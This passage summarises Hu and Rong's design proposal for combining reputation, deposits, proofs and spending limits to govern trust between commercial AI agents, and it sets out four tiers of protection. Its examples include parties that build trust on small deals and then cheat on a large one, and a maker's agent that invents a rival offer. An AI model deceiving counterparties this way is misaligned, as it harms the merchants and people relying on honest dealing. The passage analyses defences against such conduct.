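| Reputation | Other shops report how the firm treated them | It builds slowly, and reviewers may be fake |
| Constraint | The bank refuses payments over 500 euros | It can block useful work and can't judge what permitted messages say |

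Existing protocols use only some of these mechanisms. A2A relies mainly on agents' descriptions of themselves and on each company's own access controls. AP2 adds signed mandates but has no standard system of ratings or deposits.

Hu and Rong argue for combining the six because some make up for weaknesses in others. A proof can give a judge firm grounds for taking a deposit. A good reputation gives its holder more to lose, and a constraint limits the damage when a well-regarded party cheats for the first time. They warn especially about parties that behave well on small deals to build trust and then cheat on a large one. In the earlier arithmetic, g exceeds p × F on the large deal, and a spending limit helps by keeping g small.

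They propose four levels of protection. For reading public information, claims and any available credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments need signed authorisation, narrow permissions and perhaps a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences need proofs or several independent checks, and a deposit or insurance matched to the worst likely loss. For these actions, reputation may help rank candidates but can't replace the proofs. Where lives are at stake, they would use every available method and keep people involved.

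The maker's 420-euro order for oak would probably belong at the second level if the merchant accepts returns. Giving out a customer's address is harder to place, since it involves no money but nobody can undo it. Hu and Rong's proposal is a design argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how much protection each added method would provide.

Combining methods also helps less when they all depend on the same missing evidence. If a merchant never finds out that the maker's agent invented a rival offer, the maker keeps both its deposit and its reputation.
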